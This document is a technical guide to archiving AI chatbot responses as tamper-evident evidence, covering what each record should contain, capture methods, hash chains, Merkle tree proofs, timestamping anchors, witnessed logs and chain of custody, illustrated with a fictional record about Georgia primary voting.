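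Many chat products stream their answers, sending them piece by piece while the model is still writing. An archive should save each piece with its arrival time, as well as the assembled text. If the connection drops, the pieces show where the answer stopped. If a filter removes an answer after the reader has seen part of it, the pieces preserve that part, while a copy of the finished page would contain only the refusal.

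Ordinary crawlers have no accounts, so they can't reach conversations behind a login. A collector can record these from a browser that is already logged in, but the saved traffic will include cookies, short pieces of text that identify the session. Anyone who obtains a recent cookie may be able to use the account. API requests contain a secret key, which creates the same problem. The collector should replace cookies and keys with marked placeholders before sharing any file, and should document the replacement, because the shared copy no longer matches the request as sent.

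The largest gap is context that never passes through the collector's computer. A chat website often sends only the user's new message, and the provider's machines then add the system prompt, the earlier messages and any stored information about the user. Even a perfect recording of the traffic can therefore lack some of the model's input. An API gives the collector more control, because the collector's program supplies most of the context. The University of Virginia's *Data Management* guide for researchers recommends documenting all of it, including earlier messages and retrieved documents. It also warns that when a conversation gets too long for the model, the excess is dropped without notice.

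### What one record should contain

*Children of AI* (2023), an early proposal for archiving ChatGPT conversations, points to a number of papers that quoted or discussed such conversations without giving readers the full text. It asks researchers to note ChatGPT's version and the start and end times in GMT, then copy the conversation into a text editor or word processor. This lets readers follow the conversation, but it is not enough evidence in a dispute. Copying loses the headers and settings, and word processors often replace straight quotation marks with curly ones, which changes the hash. The University of Virginia guide advises saving the raw API response, with its settings and request identifier, not just the extracted text.

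The table below shows one record from the running example. Provider B and all the values are fictional.

| Field | Value in this record | Why the collector saves it |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | Week 20 of 2026, system B, question 137, asking 5 of 20 | Ties the record to the plan, so that a missing one leaves a visible gap |
| Time | Sent 12 May 2026, 14:03:07.2 UTC; complete 14:03:09.9 UTC | Helps the provider find the query in its own logs |
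| Clock source | Server clock, synchronised with public time servers; last measured error 4 milliseconds | Shows how precise the times are |
| Exact request | `{"model": "b-large", "input": "I'm registered to vote in Georgia but not with a party. Can I vote in the state's primary?", "max_output_tokens": 1000}` | Small differences in wording can change the answer |
| Request headers | All saved, with a placeholder for the secret key | Some settings travel in the headers |
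| Other settings | Temperature and reasoning level not sent; web search off; no system prompt | Separates the collector's choices from the provider's defaults |
| Status and errors | 200 (success) on attempt 2; attempt 1 returned 503 (service unavailable) and has its own record | Keeps failures in the archive |
| Response headers | All saved, including the provider's date, 14:03:09 GMT | Gives a second clock to compare |
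| Provider's request identifier | req_8c41f2 | Points to one entry in the provider's logs |
| Reported model version | b-large-2026-04-28 | Can reveal that a name now leads to a different model |
| Raw response body | `{"model": "b-large-2026-04-28", "output": "No. Georgia holds closed primaries, so only voters registered with a party can take part.", "stop_reason": "complete"}` | Holds the evidence itself |
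| Collector's software | panel-runner 2.3.1, with the exact code saved | Lets others check whether an edit to the program caused a change |
| Location | Server in Atlanta; internet address saved | Answers may depend on where the question comes from |
| Account state | Archive's usual API account, paid tier, no memory, new conversation | Shows what the provider could have known about the user |
| Regenerated answers | None; this is answer 1 of 1 | Prevents the collector from quietly choosing the best of several |

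The answer in this record is wrong, because Georgia doesn't register voters by party and lets them choose either party's ballot.

When the collector didn't send a temperature, the accurate entry is "not sent", even if the provider's documentation gives a default of 1.0, because the provider may change the default without updating the page. The reported model version also needs some caution, since it is only the provider's own label. It would probably show a switch like the one OpenAI made to GPT-4o in October 2024, but the provider could change the system prompt or a filter without changing the label.

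An archive should also keep complete records of errors. Many providers supply a software library for calling their API, and these libraries may retry a failed request without reporting the failure to the calling program. The collector would then see one successful answer but not the failed attempt before it. Collectors can avoid this by turning off automatic retries or recording the traffic at a lower level.

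Regenerated answers occur mostly in apps, where a user can press a button to get another answer to the same question. *Children of AI* says to keep every version and label each one, for example "Regeneration 1/3".

When web search is on, the record should include the addresses of the pages the chatbot cites, and ideally copies of those pages. Otherwise nobody will be able to tell later whether the chatbot misread its source or repeated an error in it. The collector can't rely on the Wayback Machine for copies, because some news publishers block it (Fortune, 2026).

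### Four ways to capture an answer

For an API, the best method is to save the raw traffic. The collector's program writes each request and response to a WARC file before any other code processes them. This gives the fullest record of what the collector asked and received, and it costs almost nothing, even at 40,000 queries a week. However, the file does not prove where the response came from.

Saving the encrypted traffic doesn't fix this. Webrecorder's *WACZ Signing and Verification*, a specification from a group that develops web-archiving tools, explains that TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, doesn't provide "non-repudiation". TLS lets a browser check that it is connected to the right website, but a recording of the connection can't prove to anyone else what the website sent. Both ends of the connection share the keys that protect the messages, so the collector could have forged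 the provider's half.

Browser capture is the closest equivalent for apps. A tool such as the browser extension ArchiveWeb.page records a page's network traffic while a person uses it. This can preserve details that never appear on the screen, such as a model identifier in the data sent to the browser. The capture may still fail to replay, because a chat app's scripts often need responses from a live server. The text is usually in the saved responses, but finding it may take an expert.

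The tool can save its capture as a WACZ (Web Archive Collection Zipped) file, a format that Webrecorder announced in 2021. A WACZ is a ZIP package that contains the WARC files, an index, and a list of the package's files with a hash for each. A signer hashes that list and signs the resulting hash, so one signature covers every file on the list.

Webrecorder's specification describes two kinds of signature. An anonymous signature includes only a public key, so the reader has to learn from another source whose key it is. A domain signature uses the key behind a website's security certificate, which links the package to the website's owner. It also includes a time stamp from an outside service, which must be within ten minutes of the stated creation time. In one experiment, the Associated Press embedded a signed copy of a tweet in an article. According to Webrecorder's *An update on the WACZ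 format* (2023), readers could check that Starling Lab, a research group that works on digital evidence, had created the copy, even if the author later deleted the tweet.

Either kind of signature shows only who vouches for the capture, though a domain signature also shows roughly when they signed it. The signature is much stronger evidence if an independent organisation runs the browser and signs the capture.

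Screen recordings show the typing, the wait, the answer as it appears and any text that a filter withdraws. They contain no headers or settings, and they are easy to fake, because browsers' built-in developer tools let anyone change the words on a page before recording it. Reloading the page on camera exposes the edit, but a browser extension can reapply it each time the page loads.

Screenshots are the weakest of the four. They are even easier to fake, they cut off long answers, and they usually leave out the earlier messages that may have led to the answer. But anyone can understand a screenshot at a glance, so they work well as illustrations of a fuller record.

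In the running example, raw traffic is the obvious choice for the API panel. Each of the 500 weekly app answers should get a browser capture. Recording the screen for all of them would produce more than eight hours of video a week, so screen recording makes sense only for the questions most likely to cause a dispute, such as those about voting.

### Faking an archive with a chatbot

The Harvard Library Innovation Lab, which runs the web-archiving service Perma.cc, tested in 2023 whether ChatGPT could make a convincing fake. A staff member asked ChatGPT to invent an "About" page for the lab's website from 1998, then to package the page as a WARC file. The page was good enough that its origin wasn't obvious, but getting this result took detailed and rather technical instructions.

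The WARC file was much worse. ChatGPT left out the address that the page supposedly came from. Every length it gave was wrong, so software couldn't read the file properly. The record identifiers should have been unique but weren't, and the hashes were placeholders that didn't match the content. ChatGPT did better at editing an existing archive than at building one. In a second test, the lab asked it to add the missing address and change the page's title, and it did both on the first try.

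Nearly all the errors in the first test occurred because ChatGPT couldn't calculate lengths or hashes and instead wrote text that looked like them. The lab noted that a forger could use the model to write the page and a separate program to produce the WARC records. Today's models can write and run that program themselves, so correct lengths, unique identifiers and matching hashes are now routine. The lab also wondered about forgers inventing a website's entire history, with many versions. A current model could write a script that fills two years of weekly rounds with plausibly varied answers.

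Chatbot answers are also easier to fake than websites. A website has images, style sheets and links that must be consistent with one another, while an API answer is a short piece of text with some headers. A forger can even get a false answer from the real chatbot by instructing it to reply that independents can't vote in Georgia's primary, saving the response and deleting the instruction from the saved request. The headers, model version and request identifier would all be genuine.

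Format checks still catch accidents and lazy forgeries, but passing them is now very weak evidence that a record is real. Stronger evidence has to come from outside the file. In the deleted-instruction case, the provider could use the request identifier to look up the original request, if it still has a copy. The best protection against an archive invented in one afternoon and backdated two years is an anchor from each week of that period, which a forger can't create afterwards.

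### When an archived page changes

Even without tampering, a web archive can display a page that never existed, because it can combine parts saved at different times. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) examines a weather forecast that the Wayback Machine displayed as a page from 9 December 2004. The forecast icons showed clouds and possible rain, while the satellite image showed clear skies. The archive had saved the icons within a day of the page, but it saved the satellite image nine months later. The dates on which it saved the page's various parts spanned 8.3 years.

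A file saved later than the page can still belong on it. Websites often report when a file last changed, and a logo that the archive saved in 2006 belongs on the 2004 page if it last changed in 2003, but not if it last changed in 2005. Many files that a server generates on demand have no such date, so it is uncertain whether they belong. *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015), a follow-up study, found that at most 17.9% of the archived pages were both complete and made up of parts that had existed at the same time.

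These mix-ups happen by accident, but outsiders can also cause them deliberately. In *Rewriting History*, Lerner, Kohno and Roesner (2017) changed the headlines and images on the Wayback Machine's 2011 copy of Reuters' home page without breaking into the archive. The old page loaded some of its content from another company's web domain, which had since lapsed. The researchers bought the domain and supplied new content, which every visitor to the archived page then saw. They switched the attack off after confirming that it worked.

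The Wayback Machine responded by instructing browsers not to load outside content into archived pages, and it added a feature that shows the date of each part of a page. This blocked many attacks like those in *Rewriting History*, but not all later ones. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) tested eight archiving services, including the Wayback Machine and Perma.cc. In seven of them, a website's owner could change the archived copy of their own page after the service had saved it.

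One of their methods relies on the archive returning the copy closest to the requested date. The owner puts a script in the page that asks the archive for a file from the year 2050. The archive has no such file, so it returns the newest copy it has. The owner can then change what the archived page shows by asking the archive to save a new version of that file. Archive.Today was the only service to resist this kind of attack, because it strips out scripts and keeps only the page's final appearance.

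An AI provider owns the website that hosts its shared chats, so it could in principle use these methods to change the archived copy of an embarrassing answer. Kirchner and colleagues tested only their own pages and don't suggest that AI companies do this. Perma.cc released fixes after hearing from them, and the Internet Archive and Archive.Today discussed possible remedies. Still, an old shared chat in a web archive is safer evidence if someone has inspected its code as well as its appearance.

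The simplest protection is to read the answer directly from the saved response, without replaying the page. Most of these attacks change only what the viewer sees, not the stored response. API records rarely need replay, which is another reason to rely on them where possible. When replay is necessary, the collector can do it on a computer with no internet connection to keep out content from the live web. It also helps to capture all the parts of a page in one session and save the date of each.

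None of this helps if the website recognised the crawler and sent it different content. Kirchner and colleagues found that every service's crawlers were recognisable. The Wayback Machine's, for instance, used only 19 internet addresses, and saving 21 pages was enough to reveal them all. The unannounced accounts that help detect special treatment of a collector's questions also help here.

Replay also makes it hard for outsiders to check an archive. Aturban and colleagues replayed 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives 39 times each over 442 days and computed a hash each time. Stable replay would give a page the same hash every time, but 88.45% of the pages produced more than one. The causes included scripts that loaded different images on different visits, changes in the archives' holdings and new versions of replay software. Tampering need not explain much of this variation, but a hash of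 the replayed page can't distinguish tampering from ordinary changes.

That uncertainty can matter in a public dispute. In 2018 the American television host Joy-Ann Reid claimed that someone had tampered with offensive old posts on her blog, the archived copies, or both. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies. Aturban and colleagues argue that the denial would have been stronger if an independent service had been checking those pages.

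Hashes do work normally on the stored WARC or WACZ files. The Internet Archive generally doesn't let the public download its WARC files, but a collector with a small archive can share its files with anyone who needs to check them. In this respect, an output archive can be better evidence than the Wayback Machine. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) proposes publishing the hashes and saving copies of them in several independent archives, to guard against a collector who replaces both the files and the hashes.

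### Keeping scores apart from the raw captures

Once the answers are saved, someone has to judge them, for instance by labeling the Georgia answer "wrong" or marking another as a refusal. These labels should go in separate files, because adding them to the raw capture would change its hash, and an outsider couldn't easily tell that change from tampering.

Keeping scores and raw answers in separate files also makes the scores easier to correct. A volunteer who wrongly believes that Georgia has closed primaries will mark an answer that says so as right. Someone who notices the mistake can add a corrected score with their name and the date, and leave the old score in place. The raw answer doesn't change, so people who disagree about the score are still judging the same text.

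The scoring rules may change as well. AI Watchman, for instance, didn't count GPT-4.1's silent failures to repeat a page as refusals, but another researcher might reasonably count them. That researcher could rescore the raw replies in a few minutes, but couldn't do so if the archive kept only a column of "refused" and "not refused".

The WARC format already supports this separation. The IIPC, an international consortium of web archives, publishes the text of the standard, which allows archives to store transformed versions of a document as linked records. An archive can therefore keep a translation or a copy without personal details alongside the original. A plain table is usually more convenient for scores. Each row needs the record number, the hash of the raw response, the score, the version of the scoring rule, the scorer and the date. Scorers should work from copies so that they can't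 alter the originals by mistake.

Many collectors now use an AI model as the scorer, since nobody can read 40,000 answers a week. If a June update makes the scorer stricter, the chatbots under study will seem to get worse that month. To check for this, the collector can have the updated scorer re-mark a sample of the May answers. If it gives them lower scores than the old version did, at least part of the apparent decline comes from the scorer.

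## Fixing the record in time and keeping custody of it

In the May dispute, the company's lawyer will ask how anyone can know that the collector didn't type the word "No" into the Georgia record in June. The usual defence has four steps: hash every record, chain the hashes together, combine each batch into a single hash, and deposit that hash with outsiders. The first three steps take little computation and happen on the collector's own machine, so they prove very little to a sceptic without the fourth.

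### Hashing and chaining

The program should hash each record as soon as the record is on disk. It should wait for the disk because an operating system may report a write as finished while the data is still in memory, where a crash would erase it. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) found that this wait slowed a prototype that records decisions about AI requests from about 27,000 records a second to about 240. That is still fast enough for a collector with 40,000 records a week, which would spend less than three minutes of the week waiting.

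The hash also has to cover the exact bytes. Most APIs return answers in JSON, a text format that can write the same content in several ways, so a program that opens and re-saves a file may change its hash without changing its meaning. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a tamper-evident log of AI agents' actions that avoids this by using a stricter format. A simpler option is to hash the bytes as they arrived and never save over them.

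In a plain list of hashes, each one is easy to replace on its own. In a hash chain, each hash depends on the one before it:

*h*ⱼ = H(*h*ⱼ₋₁ ‖ record *j*)

Here H is the hash formula and ‖ means "joined end to end". Changing record 3 changes *h*₃, which changes *h*₄, and so on up to the last hash, called the tip. The tip therefore depends on every record in the sequence.

*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) gives a proof of this. If two different sequences of equal length had the same tip, tracing them back would lead to a link where two different inputs produced the same hash, and nobody knows how to find such a pair for a sound hash function. Kao's argument for sequences of different lengths has a gap, because a longer chain could in principle pass through the all-zero starting value without any such pair. Storing the number of records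 with the tip closes this gap.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain exposed every reordering and nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the final entry because there was no later entry to check it against. It exposed none of the ten forks, in which someone writes a second version of the log from some point onwards and computes new hashes for it.

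Forks matter most here because a dishonest collector would edit the May answer and then rebuild the whole chain of hashes, which takes seconds. The new chain would pass every internal check, so the only way to expose it is to compare it with a hash that somebody else already holds. When Bindschaedler and colleagues compared ten forks with hashes held externally, they detected all ten.

### A tree of four records

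To check a single record in a chain, the checker also needs every later record, some of which may contain material that the collector can't share. A Merkle tree avoids this problem by combining the hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until only one hash, called the root, is left.

A toy version is small enough to check by hand. Suppose records A, B, C and D have the hashes 41, 17, 88 and 52. To combine a left hash *L* with a right hash *R*, take the last two digits of 3*L* + 7*R*. (This formula would be useless for security. Real trees mostly use SHA-256, whose hashes are 32 bytes long.)

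```
                 root = 22
                /         \
           AB = 42       CD = 28
           /    \         /    \
       A = 41  B = 17  C = 88  D = 52
```

To prove that C is in the tree, the collector hands over record C and two hashes: 52, which belongs on its right, and 42, which belongs on the left one level up. The checker, who got the root 22 from an outside party, does the following:

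1. Hash record C, which gives 88.
2. Combine 88 with 52: 3 × 88 + 7 × 52 = 628, so the result is 28.
3. Combine 42 with 28: 3 × 42 + 7 × 28 = 322, so the result is 22, which matches.

If someone had edited C so that its hash became 89, step 2 would give 31 and step 3 would give 43. The two hashes the collector handed over are called an inclusion proof. With real hashes, the proof reveals practically nothing about A, B and D.

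*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines the tree more exactly. It adds a byte with the value zero to the front of each record, and a byte with the value one to the front of each pair of hashes, before hashing them. Without these bytes, somebody could pass off a pair of joined hashes as a record. If the number of records isn't a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two below the total and the right branch takes the rest.

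Some other designs fill an uneven tree by repeating the last hash. A batch of three records then has the same root as a batch of four in which the last record appears twice. This is a problem in an archive where the number of wrong answers matters. Beshane's prototype also repeats hashes, but it signs the number of records along with the root, so the two batches can't be confused.

### A week of the running example

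A tree of depth 15 holds up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 records and a tree of depth 16 up to 65,536, so a week's 40,000 records need depth 16. A proof that the Georgia answer is among them takes 16 hashes of 32 bytes, or 512 bytes. Under the rule of Laurie and colleagues, the last 7,232 records of the week sit in a smaller branch and need at most 14 hashes. Computing time is negligible; Beshane's prototype built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds.

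The collector can then chain the weeks together, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do with their batches. If *M*ₜ is the root of week *t*'s tree, the hash to lodge is

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

Anyone who holds the hash for week 21 can therefore also check week 20. If the collector forgets to lodge a hash one week, the next one still covers that week, though with a later date. Each proof needs one more hash, because a checker who has worked out *M*₂₀ also needs *R*₁₉ to get to *R*₂₀. The Georgia proof grows to 544 bytes as a result.

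The batch should also include the question panel, the query program and the scoring rules. A scoring rule anchored in April can't have been written to fit answers collected in May. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes something similar for public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. The agency would sign a description of the approved model and scoring rubric and put it in a public log, so that it couldn't quietly change either one afterwards.

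### Lodging the root with outsiders

A time-stamping authority is a service that signs hashes together with the current time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard procedure. The collector sends the root, and the authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a small file called a token. The authority never receives the records, and the token doesn't name the person who asked for it. The baseline policy in *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) requires the time to be accurate to within one second.

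The weak point is the authority's private key. A thief who has it can issue tokens with any past date, so Adams and colleagues say that nobody can trust tokens signed with a stolen key. One of their remedies is to get tokens from two authorities, since a forger would then need both keys. The collector should also have old tokens stamped again before the key that signed them expires.

OpenTimestamps relies on Bitcoin's blockchain instead of an authority. The blockchain is a public list of transactions, grouped into blocks, with copies on thousands of computers. Each block contains the hash of the one before, so the blocks form a hash chain that no single party can rebuild. In his 2016 announcement of the service, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd explained that it combines hashes from many users in one Merkle tree and puts the root into a single transaction, which makes the service free to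 use. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* later reported that Todd had used it to timestamp the archive's 750 million files.

The collector gets a receipt in about a second, but Bitcoin takes a few hours to confirm it. Until the collector downloads the finished proof, the receipt depends on a server that might disappear. Collectors should therefore routinely download finished proofs the next day. After that, a checker needs only the record, the proof and a copy of the blockchain.

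The time in the proof comes from the miner, the computer operator who added the block. Todd expects it to be right to within two or three hours, and almost certainly within a day. For more certainty, Todd's *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps* (2016) suggests taking the latest time in a run of *N* blocks, starting with the one that holds the stamp, and adding two hours. If dishonest miners hold a share *q* of the computing power, the chance that they made all *N* blocks is *q*ᴺ. Even with *q* = 0.5, that chance is below 1% for seven blocks.

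Another developer, Tom Harding, objected that the formula ignores miners who build a rival chain in secret. Todd accepted the point but replied that a checker with an up-to-date copy of the main chain would reject the rival blocks. None of this matters much for deciding whether an answer dates from May or June. Rounding the time up to the next day is good enough for that.

A collector can also write hashes directly to a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the price on Ethereum from transactions on a test network. At the fees they assumed, a hash costs about $6.90 on the main chain and a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. Anchoring one hash a day for a year would cost about $2,500 on the main chain and less than $1 on the cheaper network. They argue that a public blockchain is the only anchor two opponents can use without agreeing in advance whom to trust.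 This is an advantage for a collector, who has no such agreement with the provider, but they based the comparison on reasoning and did not test the alternatives.

The oldest method is to deposit the root with a library, preferably together with the records, and have the library note the date it received them. This is much less precise, but a librarian can explain it in a sentence, and some people will believe a librarian more readily than a blockchain. A library that holds the full records also protects against their loss, which the other anchors don't. If the collector's disk fails and only the roots survive, they prove that some archive existed, but nobody can read it.

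### Public logs and their witnesses

None of these anchors stops someone from stamping conflicting records and later showing only the useful one. Todd gives the example of a person who expects an argument about what a colleague wrote, and so makes and stamps two conflicting chat logs. A collector could likewise keep two archives with genuine stamps from May, one in which the chatbot wrongly tells independents that they can't vote and another in which it answers correctly.

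A public append-only log makes this harder, because everyone can see what the collector has lodged. Laurie and colleagues describe the best-known example, Certificate Transparency, whose logs list the digital certificates that vouch for websites. A website's owner can watch these logs for certificates that nobody should have issued. Certificate Transparency logs accept only certificates, so an output archive needs another kind of log. *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* describes one candidate, Rekor, a public log of signing events run by the software-signing project Sigstore. The collector would sign each week's root and have Rekor record the signature. If the collector has announced one signing key and one log from the start, anyone could see a second archive in the same log, and one lodged elsewhere would look suspicious.

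The operator of such a log must be able to show that nobody has rewritten it, and can do so with a consistency proof. The toy log above has four entries and the root 22. If three more entries arrive and the branch that holds them has a hash of 60, the new root is the last two digits of 3 × 22 + 7 × 60 = 486, which is 86. A reader who wrote down 22 last month needs only the number 60 to check that the new log still begins with the same four entries.

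The proof is longer when the old log doesn't fill a whole branch, but it stays small. Going from three entries to seven takes four hashes, for example. If each of the 2.08 million records in a year of the running example went into one growing log, a consistency proof would need at most 22 hashes, or 704 bytes.

A dishonest operator can still keep two logs and show one to the reporter and the other to the company. Each would receive valid proofs and see nothing wrong. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as a split view, and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

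Witnesses reduce the need to trust the log's operator. According to Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network*, a witness is an outside party that checks that entries are only added to a log, never changed or removed. It stores the last root it saw. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. *tlog cosignature*, a technical specification for these signatures, explains that readers can require signatures from a quorum of witnesses before trusting an inclusion proof.

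Suppose a reader requires signatures from three of five witnesses. Two conflicting histories would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, and an honest witness would refuse. This works only if the witnesses are independent, so five computers that belong to the collector add no protection. A university, a newspaper and a rival archive would be much better. The collector could even invite the provider to run a witness, since a witness sees only hashes.

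The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda notes that newer logs also improve on Certificate Transparency by having users check an entry's inclusion proof instead of accepting the log's signed promise to add the entry.

| Anchor | Cost | Precision | Whom one must trust | How long the proof lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-stamping authority | Low, and some are free | About a second | The authority and its care of its key | Until the key expires or leaks, unless the collector renews the stamp |
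| Bitcoin through OpenTimestamps | Free | A few hours, or a day to be safe | Bitcoin's miners, as long as the dishonest ones are a minority | As long as copies of the blockchain survive and the hash formula is sound |
| Public log with witnesses | Free or low | Seconds or minutes, if the witnesses date their signatures | Enough of the witnesses | As long as someone keeps the proof and the signing keys are safe |
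| Deposit with a library | Staff time | A day | The library's staff and records | As long as the library keeps its records |

These methods fail for different reasons, so combining them makes sense. The running example could reasonably use OpenTimestamps every night, two time-stamping authorities and a witnessed log every week, and a library deposit every month.

### The gap before the anchor

An anchor makes it possible to detect edits that a collector makes to answers after a dispute has begun. It doesn't show that the archive contains everything it should, or that a record is true, since a collector could invent an answer and anchor it the same day.

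The collector can also rewrite records between capture and anchoring. If they lodge a root only on Sunday night, they can still change Monday's records six days later. That may not matter for a complaint made in June, but if a newspaper reports on wrong voting answers on Thursday 14 May, the company's lawyer can suggest that the collector altered Tuesday's Georgia record to match the story. Anchoring every night reduces the time available for changes to a day. The collector can still use one tree for the week, adding records as they arrive, with a consistency proof linking Tuesday night's root to Sunday's.

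A collector might also deliberately delay an anchor to gain more time to alter the records. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that outsiders watch for irregular anchors, which is easy if the collector publishes the timetable. An unexplained four-day gap in May, for example, would be good reason to suspect the records from those days.

Anchors also limit the damage from a break-in, provided the collector can establish when it happened. If an intruder gets into the server on 20 May, the records anchored by 19 May are safe to use as long as an intact copy survives. Everything captured after the break-in is doubtful, even with a valid stamp, because the intruder could have changed it before the program hashed it.

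Finally, an anchored record may be older than its label. A collector could ask a question in April and file the answer under May. Because each week's hash includes the previous week's, the collector must have put the batch together after the previous hash existed, but the answers inside could still be older. The provider's date in the response headers is some evidence of when the answer was given, though the collector could have forged it.

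### Custody

Cryptography can't show who had access to a file before it was anchored, or why two copies differ. To show these things, the collector needs a chain of custody. The best model is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), a guide from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) for people who gather online evidence of war crimes and other abuses.

For material that may become evidence, OHCHR recommends capturing at least the web address, the page's source code and a full image of the page. Ideally, the investigator also saves details of the collection, similar to those in the Georgia record. They should compute a hash at the moment of collection, note any conversion, and write a technical report for each item. For API answers, the endpoint and the raw request and response replace the page and its source code. A program can generate the reports, since 40,000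 a week are too many to write by hand.

Two parts of the protocol don't suit an output archive. It advises investigators to conceal themselves by using internet addresses in several countries, which would spoil a question panel that depends on a fixed location. It also tells them to judge whether an item is relevant before collecting it. This is sensible for investigators who can't copy everything online, but someone collecting AI outputs this way would keep the striking answers and lose the dull ones.

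OHCHR's advice on storage also works well for archives of AI outputs. It recommends backups, logs of each user's actions, and an evidence store separate from the main network, with one part connected to the internet and one disconnected. In the running example, the query program would write to the connected part. Each night an archivist would move the sealed records to the disconnected part, which holds the originals. Scorers, reporters and lawyers would get working copies.

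No single person should be able to alter the archive and hide the change. A small project can manage with three roles: an operator who runs the query program, an archivist who looks after the originals, and a scorer who has no access to the program or the originals. The operator shouldn't be able to delete originals, and the archivist shouldn't have sole control of the outside anchors.

The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* explains that investigators traditionally attached a form to each piece of evidence, listing everyone who handled, analysed or modified it. The digital equivalent is a log that the collector hashes and anchors along with the records. The invented entries below concern the Georgia answer. A real log would give people's names.

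| Date (2026) | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Operator's program | Saved and hashed the answer at 14:03 UTC |
| 12 May | Operator's program | Sent the night's root to OpenTimestamps |
| 13 May | Archivist | Downloaded the finished proof and moved the original to the disconnected store |
| 18 May | Archivist | Sent the week's files to a library and a university, which both computed the expected root |
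| 19 May | Scorer | Received a working copy and marked the answer "wrong" |
| 9 June | Archivist | Gave the reporter a copy with its inclusion proof |
| 1 July | University | Found a damaged file in a routine check and replaced it with the library's copy |

The last entry shows why several institutions should hold copies and check them regularly. Disks decay and people delete things by accident, so each institution should recompute the hashes at least a few times a year and report the result even when nothing is wrong. With an anchored root, one intact copy is enough to repair the others. Only an intact copy produces that root, so the institutions don't need to vote on which copy is right. Storage also costs little, because at 5 kilobytes a record, a year of the running example takes up only about 10 gigabytes.

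### Keys, formats and ageing formulas

If a collector loses their own signing key, they have to announce a new one, but anyone can still check the old signatures with the old public key. Theft is worse, because the thief can sign false records and backdate them. Signatures from before the theft remain credible if the collector had each one time-stamped when they made it. The collector should announce a theft at once, with its date if known.

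Readers must get the public key from somewhere other than the archive. Otherwise a forger could replace the records, the signatures and the key together, and the signatures would still verify. Publishing the key in several places on the first day of the project prevents this. If the stored files are encrypted, two people in different institutions should each have a copy of the decryption key, because the files can't be read without it.

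File formats become obsolete slowly. WARC and JSON are openly documented, and a programmer in thirty years could probably write a reader for either in a day. If files must be converted, the archivist should still keep the originals, because the old proofs apply only to their exact bytes.

Hash formulas are a bigger worry. Adams and colleagues used MD5 and SHA-1 as examples in 2001, but researchers have since found ways to make two different files with the same hash under either formula. A collector who still used MD5 could prepare two versions of an answer, anchor their shared hash, and choose between them later.

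SHA-256 has no such known weakness, but a long-lived archive has to plan for one. When experts begin to recommend a successor, the archivist should hash all the originals and their old proofs with the new formula and anchor the result. This must happen while SHA-256 is still sound, so that the new anchor shows the records and their proofs existed before anyone could have exploited a weakness. The old dates then remain believable.

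## Proving that the answer came from the provider's model

Even if the company's lawyer accepts that the Georgia record existed on 12 May and that nobody has edited it since, the lawyer can still argue that the collector made it up that afternoon and anchored its hash the same night. An invented record anchored this way would pass every check on its date and integrity. *VCT* (2026), a proposal for verifiable chatbot transcripts, describes the resulting imbalance in a dispute, where one side presents the records and the other can't reliably tell whether they are genuine, complete or selectively put together.

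It helps to decide early what the record has to prove. The voter mostly needs to show that the company's server sent the answer, because her complaint is about what the chatbot told people, whichever model produced it. A researcher who suspects the provider quietly switched to a cheaper model has to show which model produced the answer, which is much harder.

### Why the encrypted connection proves nothing

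A recording of the encrypted TLS traffic can't prove that the answer came from the provider's model, because the collector holds the same keys as the provider. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) explains why. When a connection opens, the server proves its identity with a digital signature, and the two computers agree on secret keys. Each message after that carries a tag instead of a signature. The tag is a short number computed from the message and a shared key, and the recipient recomputes it to check that nobody altered the message on the way.

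In a toy version, suppose the shared key is 37, the code for "Yes" is 21, the code for "No" is 14, and the tag is the last two digits of the key times the code. The server sends "Yes" with the tag 77, because 37 × 21 = 777. The collector needs the key to check this tag, and can use the same key to work out that "No" would have the tag 18 (37 × 14 = 518) and save that pair instead. The forged message is as valid as the real one. The signature from the start of the connection doesn't help, because it doesn't cover anything the server sent afterwards.

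*Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), from TLSNotary, an open-source project for proving where web data came from, compares such a recording to a screenshot. Nobody can turn the recording into proof later, because a witness has to take part while the connection is open.

### Several collectors at once

The simplest way to corroborate an archive is to compare it with another one. Suppose a university puts 20 of the panel's voting questions to the same systems in the same week, using its own accounts and its own program. The two sets of answers won't match word for word, but the error rates should be similar. If the collector reports 17 wrong answers out of 20 on Georgia and the university gets 16, it is hard to believe that the collector invented them. If the chatbot were really right nine times out of ten, and its answers were independent, an honest university would have less than a one-in-a-billion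 chance of getting 16 or more wrong answers.

Asking each of five systems 20 questions, 20 times each, produces 2,000 answers a week. The output would cost about $50 a week even if every system charged GPT-6 Astra's price. Each collector should anchor its results before seeing the other's, so that neither can adjust its numbers to match.

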